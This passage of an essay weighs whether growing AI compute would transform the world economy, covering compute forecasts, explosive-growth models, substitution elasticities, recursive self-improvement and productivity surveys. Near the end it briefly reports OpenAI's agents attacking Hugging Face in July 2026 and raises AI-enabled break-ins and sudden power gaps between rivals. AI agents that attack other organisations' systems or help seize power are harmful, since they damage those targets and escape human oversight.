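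Slower growth in compute therefore slows progress in two ways, because developers have smaller training runs and find fewer improvements. Whitfill and colleagues observe that task length and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Given the equations, this implies that task length is a power of effective compute and its growth rate is proportional to that of research compute. Suppose a developer's research compute grows fourfold a year and task length doubles every seven months. If compute growth slows to twofold a year, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale, task length doubles every 14 months. It then takes almost four years to grow tenfold, instead of two.

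Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own projections of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. If the old trend continued, AI would succeed at half of month-long tasks in 2029, but with the slowdown it would reach that level in 2033. The delay for an 80% success rate would be seven years, because models reach that level later and more of the progress toward it falls in the slow period.

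The forecast assumes that compute, not researchers' time, limits algorithmic progress. This is a strong assumption, because it rules out AI researchers speeding up progress on a fixed number of chips. The forecast also assumes a steady trend that may already have broken. Epoch AI found that task lengths have grown faster since reasoning models arrived. This is hard to reconcile with strict proportionality, because OpenAI's total computing power grew at about the same rate in 2025 as in 2024 and a smaller share of it went to research. If one new method could change the relationship in 2024, another could do so during a slowdown. Still, the model shows how a critic can accept every past trend and expect much later dates.

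### Whose compute, and for what

Whitfill and colleagues used the research compute of a single company, and the world total would have been the wrong input for their question. The ability of the best model depends on what one developer can put into research and training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of the five largest developers was using in December 2025:

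| Developer | H100e in use (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the roughly 16 million that were probably running at the time. Much of the rest does work that has little to do with the frontier. Google says about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business, which includes outside customers. Epoch AI cites outside estimates that around half of Meta's went to choosing posts and advertisements for its users in mid-2025. Some also goes to smaller developers, free open models, image generators, robots and biology.

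Developers also divide their computing power between research and serving customers. At OpenAI, research and training took about half in 2025, down from a larger share in 2024. Half of its 1.74 million H100e was about 5% of the chips then running in the world. When the compute stock triples, the compute available for the next model may grow by more or less than that, depending on how many customers are using the current one. Serving customers takes chips away from research, but it also brings in money for more chips.

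OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while cumulative sales of AI chips grew 12- or 13-fold. This difference in growth will disappear once the leading developers have no more chips to take from other users. If a developer's research compute then grew threefold a year instead of fourfold, the length of tasks AI can complete would double about every nine months instead of every seven, under the model of Whitfill and colleagues. At 2.5-fold growth, the recent rate for chip sales, it would double every ten to eleven months.

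## How far more capable machines change the economy

Suppose compute keeps doubling and researchers write software that lets machines do most of the work people do. Premise 5 is that the world would then change. Economists have studied this step more than anyone else, and they mostly ask how much faster gross world product (GWP) would grow. GWP now grows by about 3% a year, so it doubles about every 23 years. It leaves out some of the changes that matter most, but historians have estimated it going back thousands of years, so forecasters can compare their forecasts with the past.

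### What an hour of thinking costs

The brain runs on 20 watts of power, which costs a fraction of a cent an hour. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman asks what would happen if machines did the work of top professionals on as little power. A cent's worth of electricity would then buy work that now costs hundreds of dollars, and firms would rush to build the chips needed to run these machines.

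Shulman also estimates how much machine labour the Earth could support:

1. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5% of it would give 10¹⁶ watts.
2. Shared among eight billion people, that is more than a million watts each.
3. At 20 watts per brain equivalent, each person could have 50,000 machine workers.
4. A machine that works all 8,760 hours of the year at $100 an hour does $876,000 worth of work. Fifty thousand of them would do about $44 billion worth a year for each person.

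Step 4 uses today's wages, but wages would fall if the supply of labour grew that much. The result therefore shows how much work machines could do, but overstates what anyone would earn from it. Today's chips are also far less energy-efficient than the brain. An H100 matches one brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but draws 700 watts. If computing per watt keeps rising by 25% a year, chips will take about 16 years to match the brain's efficiency.

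The argument does not depend on machines being much cleverer than people. Japan has a much larger economy than Singapore mainly because it has many more people, and Shulman expects more machines to enlarge an economy in the same way if they can do everything workers do. The diminishing returns that researchers find in chess and weather forecasting therefore matter little to his argument. He accepts that an economy a trillion times larger might extend storm forecasts by only a week or so.

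### Explosive growth

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked whether gross world product could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100, which he calls explosive growth. At 30% a year, the world economy would double every 2.6 years.

Davidson starts with the historical record. Annual growth in gross world product (GWP) took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If that pattern continued, growth would reach 30% within a few decades. His colleague David Roodman found that a simple curve fits estimates of GWP back to 10,000 BCE, and the curve reaches infinity in 2047. Infinite output is impossible, and Davidson lists such results among the objections to models of this kind.

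He explains the acceleration with a feedback loop. New ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when people in richer countries began having fewer children as output rose. Output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate of roughly 2% a year since about 1900. AI could restore the loop, because an economy could turn extra output into more AI systems, though not into more researchers.

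The experts in the most thorough survey Davidson found all thought it 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But the survey gave them growth figures only for the twentieth century and did not mention AI. Davidson concluded that explosive growth is "plausible but far from certain". He found stagnation plausible too, since new ideas would come more slowly as the number of new researchers shrank.

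His loop assumes premise 4, since it requires AI that can replace people very effectively in both production and research. The historical curve alone is weak support, because estimates of ancient output are rough and the most recent 120 years, which have the best data, show no acceleration.

### When output follows compute

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives the clearest model of an economy in which the premises hold. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council of Anthropic. He assumes that researchers develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to do any kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and that the world's compute grows without limit.

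His model divides work into two kinds. An economy cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, whereas supplementary work, such as live performance, can stay fixed without holding growth back. Restrepo proves that machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. If all work is a bottleneck, the economy ends up with this formula:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Before AGI, production needs both people and machines. Afterwards their contributions add up, so output is Y = A(Q + H), where Q is the world's compute, H is human labour, measured by the compute needed to replace it, and A is the output per unit of compute. Once Q is much larger than H, output grows as fast as compute.

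Suppose that replacing one person's work takes the compute of one brain and that all chips do useful work. Under the formula, workers receive half of all income at the crossing, when Q equals H. Output grows at the growth rate of Q multiplied by Q/(Q + H), so its growth speeds up before the crossing. Twenty million H100e match only 0.24% of humanity, so doubling them would raise output by about 0.24%. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, output growth would pass 30% a year when Q reached a quarter of H, two doublings before the crossing. If the stock grew by only 25% a year, output growth could never exceed 25% a year.

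Restrepo then lets machines do science as well. If compute grows at a rate g, output in the long run grows at g × (1 + 1/β), where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With β at 2 and compute growing by 20% a year, output grows by 30%. Growth is faster than without machine science, but it settles at a constant rate instead of accelerating without limit. This depends on his assumption that compute grows at a fixed rate regardless of output. If higher output led to more investment in chips, growth could accelerate.

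In Restrepo's model, total wages cannot fall below their old level, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce as much as before. However, labour's share of income falls towards zero, and the owners of compute receive nearly all of it. Restrepo's title refers to the day when half of all people could stop working and output would barely fall. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise smoothly, but if software is scarce, each breakthrough can suddenly cut the wages of a whole occupation.

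In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that inputs such as rare earth minerals could still limit growth. Restrepo's result needs AI to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour. They also doubt that firms will automate everything they could. They cite an estimate that, for tasks computer vision could already do, employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. But they think Restrepo assumes more than he needs to. Automating only some of the work could be enough for unlimited growth if the remaining tasks are useful but never become extremely valuable.

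Physical work may take longest to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's assumption that replacing people takes about the same compute for every type of task. Moravec's paradox is that movement and perception, which people find easy, can take far more computing than mathematics. If the physical tasks that are bottlenecks need enough compute, people keep doing them for a long time and keep a share of income. If no amount of compute is enough, people keep that share permanently.

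### Why earlier computers changed so little

Felten's observation that a ten-billion-fold rise in computing power left human life much the same is also an objection to premise 5. In the same post for Princeton CITP, he compares exponential growth in machine intelligence to a savings account that pays 1% interest, which also grows exponentially but doesn't make anyone unimaginably rich. People value computing only for how it improves things they care about, such as health, and each doubling seems to improve those things less than the last.

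Shulman accepts the history but explains it differently. Early computers replaced people employed to do arithmetic by hand. Billions of times more arithmetic did not create billions of times more value, because the rest of the economy did not grow with it. He estimates that each doubling of compute has raised the computer industry's revenue by about 15%, or a fifth of a doubling. At that rate, a ten-billion-fold rise in compute would raise revenue only about a hundredfold. As computers take on a wider range of work, he expects the revenue gain from each doubling of compute to rise towards a full doubling or more.

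In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q, described two possible results of a thousandfold increase in computing power. Computers might do mostly the same things at almost no cost, in which case their contribution to growth would fade to zero and the rest of the economy would carry on as usual. Or they might take over more and more activities, each of which would then improve as fast as computers do. This happened in communications around 1990, when the rate of technical progress jumped from 4 or 5% a year to about 70%.

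Which of these happens depends on how strongly people respond when computing gets cheaper. Computing takes a growing share of the economy if a 1% fall in price makes people buy more than 1% more, and a shrinking share if they buy less than that. Quiggin calls this a knife-edge, because growth stays near 3% only if the response is very close to 1%. In 2005 he thought it was slightly above 1%. Shulman's ratio implies about 1.25%, if falling prices explain all the extra purchases, so he and Quiggin roughly agree about the past.

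### A thousand times more compute

The same question arises in production. The elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Take an economy with two equally weighted inputs, compute (C) and everything else (R), both starting at 1. Economists often use this formula:

Y = [½ × C^ρ + ½ × R^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If compute grows a thousandfold and everything else stays the same, output depends on σ. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(½ × 0.001 + ½), or just under 2. When σ is 2, ρ is ½ and output is (½ × √1,000 + ½)², or about 266. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = √(C × R).

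| Increase in compute | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

With σ at 0.5, output can never more than double, however much compute people add. Even if architectural drawings were free, for example, a house would still need bricks and builders. Almost all income would go to the owners of the scarce input. With σ at 2, compute would earn 97% of all income after the thousandfold rise.

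The equal weights are generous because they assume that compute earns half of all income at the start, while AI investment is now only about 1% of GWP. If compute has a weight of 1%, a thousandfold rise adds 1% to output when σ is 0.5, and 71% when σ is 2. A millionfold rise still adds only 1% when σ is 0.5, but multiplies output by about 120 when σ is 2. So in this model, growth in compute transforms the economy only if substitution is easy and compute has either a large weight or a very large rise.

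Compute's weight need not stay at 1%, because each task that machines take over moves from everything else to compute. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, models this process in an economy of many tasks that substitute poorly for one another. Automated tasks become cheap, and spending shifts towards the remaining ones. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who noticed that services such as live music get relatively more expensive as manufacturing gets more efficient. Even when machines do most tasks, essential tasks that are hard to improve can hold back growth.

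The cost disease is a serious objection to explosive growth, but it depends on some essential tasks remaining impossible to automate indefinitely. Aghion, Jones and Jones also found conditions under which growth does explode. In Restrepo's model, the economy escapes the cost disease because machines can eventually do every bottleneck task. The disagreement is mainly about how long the last few tasks will take to automate, which economic theory can't settle.

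### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that explosive growth had begun. He argues that rapid progress in computers implies nothing about growth by itself, because "the economy does not run on bits alone". If computers substitute poorly for other inputs, improving them eventually stops affecting growth, but if they substitute easily, growth keeps accelerating. In his simulation, labour stays constant, the technology of information capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 1.25. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then rises off his chart after about 70 years. By year 80 wages are growing by 200% a year, even though workers receive almost none of total income.

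He then compared this pattern with American data. On the demand side, he examined 89 categories of consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending, which slowed growth in total consumption by about 0.1% a year. Spending on information technology did take a growing share, but he found no consistent sign that lower prices were the reason. On the supply side, he ran six tests:

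| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (σ above 1) | σ is close to 1, and the data cannot show which side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
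| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | It has fallen slowly relative to output since 1960 | Negative |
| Information makes up a rising share of capital | Rising, although the share of computer equipment fell recently | Positive |
| Poor measurement hides a productivity boom | No broad acceleration in industries outside information technology | Negative |

In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity, at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. If the recent trend continues, the share would reach 80% around 2100. The trend in information capital implies an even later date.

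Nordhaus (2021) published a revised version with slightly different tests. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum thread about it, gives slow wage growth as another sign against a singularity. One participant agreed that slow productivity growth and extrapolations that put a singularity far off both count against one happening soon, and on that evidence alone put the chance of one by 2100 below 50%, but thought the method relied on a small amount of short-term data. Others compared the method with Roodman's curve, which uses 12,000 years of data but contains much less economic theory.

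The 2017 tests are good evidence that the computers of 1960 to 2014 did not cause an acceleration, but much weaker evidence about AI. Their data end before AI investment became a noticeable share of the economy, and the long waits they project come from extending slow trends, whereas the hypothesis is that those trends will speed up. Data from the late 2020s would make the tests more useful. In the example with a 1% weight and σ at 2, compute growing 2.5-fold a year would rise a thousandfold in seven and a half years and add an average of about 7% a year to growth, which would be hard to miss.

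### AI that improves AI

A separate argument for premise 5 relies on machines speeding up their own development. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Whether this follows depends on how quickly it gets harder to design better machines.

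Felten shows how the loop could exist without an explosion. Suppose intelligence grows at a speed proportional to its own logarithm. A machine with an intelligence of 10 might add 1 unit a year, one with 100 would add 2, and one with 10,000 would add 4. The smarter machine adds more each year, but its growth rate falls from 10% to 2% and then to 0.04% a year. Over a long time T, intelligence grows roughly in proportion to T × log T, only slightly faster than linear growth. Felten chose the logarithm because chess programs improve that way. He thinks machine design is probably similar but says nobody can know for sure.

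Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reduce the dispute to a measurable quantity, the percentage by which progress speeds up when the technology gets 1% better, with people and compute held constant. If this figure is above 1%, improvement accelerates by itself, but if it is below 1%, progress fizzles out unless outside inputs keep growing. In Felten's model the figure is about 0.4% at an intelligence of 10 and 0.2% at 100. In the model from Solomonoff's 1985 essay, where growth depends on the square of the research community, it is close to 2% once the community is large. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow assumes a figure above 1%, which he did not show.

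Their estimate for AI measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and goes around the loop in three steps:

1. A new model scores one point higher and makes AI research x% more productive.
2. Algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more research effort should eventually make algorithms 1% more efficient.
3. Making algorithms 2.7 times more efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index. An x% gain therefore adds about 0.065 × x points.

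The loop sustains itself if step 3 returns more than the point that step 1 put in, which requires x to be at least 15. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and Anthropic's staff estimated that its Claude Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point. Each point would then bring roughly another 0.6, so one initial point would grow to about 2.4 in total. The loop would amplify progress from other sources but would not sustain itself.

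Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also say that gains per point have been rising, so the loop could pass the threshold later. The threshold itself is very sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress. If research effort triples each year, it changes as follows:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 42% |
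| 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

All three rates appear among the published estimates. At the highest rate, even a 9% gain would be enough for acceleration. A twofold speed-up, about 4% a point, would still fall short. Developers have recently been spending far more compute on AI research assistants, so research effort may be growing faster than threefold, which would raise all three thresholds. It is therefore reasonable to doubt that an acceleration has already begun, but the calculation gives little reason to be confident that one is far off.

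Even a loop that passes the threshold could stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute use to zero, overall efficiency would only double, as in the example with σ at 0.5. A developer with a fixed number of chips could also stall if algorithmic progress depends on ever larger training runs.

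The loop could also accelerate without affecting the economy much. AI research mostly rewards skills whose results computers can check, such as making a program run faster. AI might therefore improve quickly at programming and mathematics but slowly at nursing, negotiation or running a business. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. Solving old problems in mathematics, though remarkable, would not by itself produce 30% growth.

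In a 2025 study by METR, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. Clark's forecast is for a different event, which could happen without any acceleration.

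### What workers and firms report

Workers who use AI most report large gains. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, reports that the company's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models released in 2025.

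Self-reports can be badly wrong. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a trial for METR in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. They could use AI on about half the tasks, chosen at random. They took 19% longer on those tasks, but afterwards believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. The trial used models from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about the size of the gains in 2026. But it shows why the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff estimated for themselves needs an independent check.

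Lines of code are also a poor measure of output, since programmers can write more code without making anything more useful. Coding is only part of an engineer's job. If it takes 30% of their time and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole job goes only 36% faster. Results from Anthropic and OpenAI on machine-learning tasks show a similar gap. Models generally beat people who spend 8 to 40 hours on a well-defined optimisation problem, but fail at most complex debugging.

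The effects are much smaller across the wider economy. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 5,000 executives for *Firm Data on AI*, and nine in ten reported no effect from AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three. Both are less than half a per cent a year, compared with the 30% annual growth that Davidson calls explosive.

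These findings are compatible. If software work made up 2% of an economy and became twice as productive, total output would rise by about 1%. Firms also take years to reorganise around a new technology, and executives may not notice gains that employees make on their own. Both sides can explain the small numbers, but a sceptic expects them to stay small because software is a small part of the economy, while Shulman expects them to grow as AI learns to do more of the work in other sectors. Surveys could best distinguish these views by showing whether productivity starts rising in firms outside technology.

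AI use is growing faster than its measured effects on output. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues say that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but that investors still fund much of their spending. That spending therefore depends partly on what investors expect customers to pay later.

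### Effects that output figures miss

Output figures count what people pay for, so they miss much of the value of free or cheap services. If a technology's price falls towards zero, GWP records little of the gain, even if the technology improves many lives. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) describe online experiments in which people chose between keeping their chatbots and accepting money to give them up. They estimate that users gain substantially more than AI firms earn in revenue.

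Some large harms hardly show up in output either. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the companies had to investigate and repair the damage. National accounts can count such work as output when firms buy it from outside specialists. An attack that shut down a power grid for a month would reduce output, but the loss might be small next to the political consequences. Someone who waits for 30% growth before agreeing that the world has changed could miss such events.

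A change in who holds power might show up even less in economic output. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a rapid acceleration could open a wide gap in capability between companies or countries that were recently almost equal, and that laws and democratic procedures could fall behind. A government whose AI could break into every rival's computers would gain great power over them before it produced or sold anything more.
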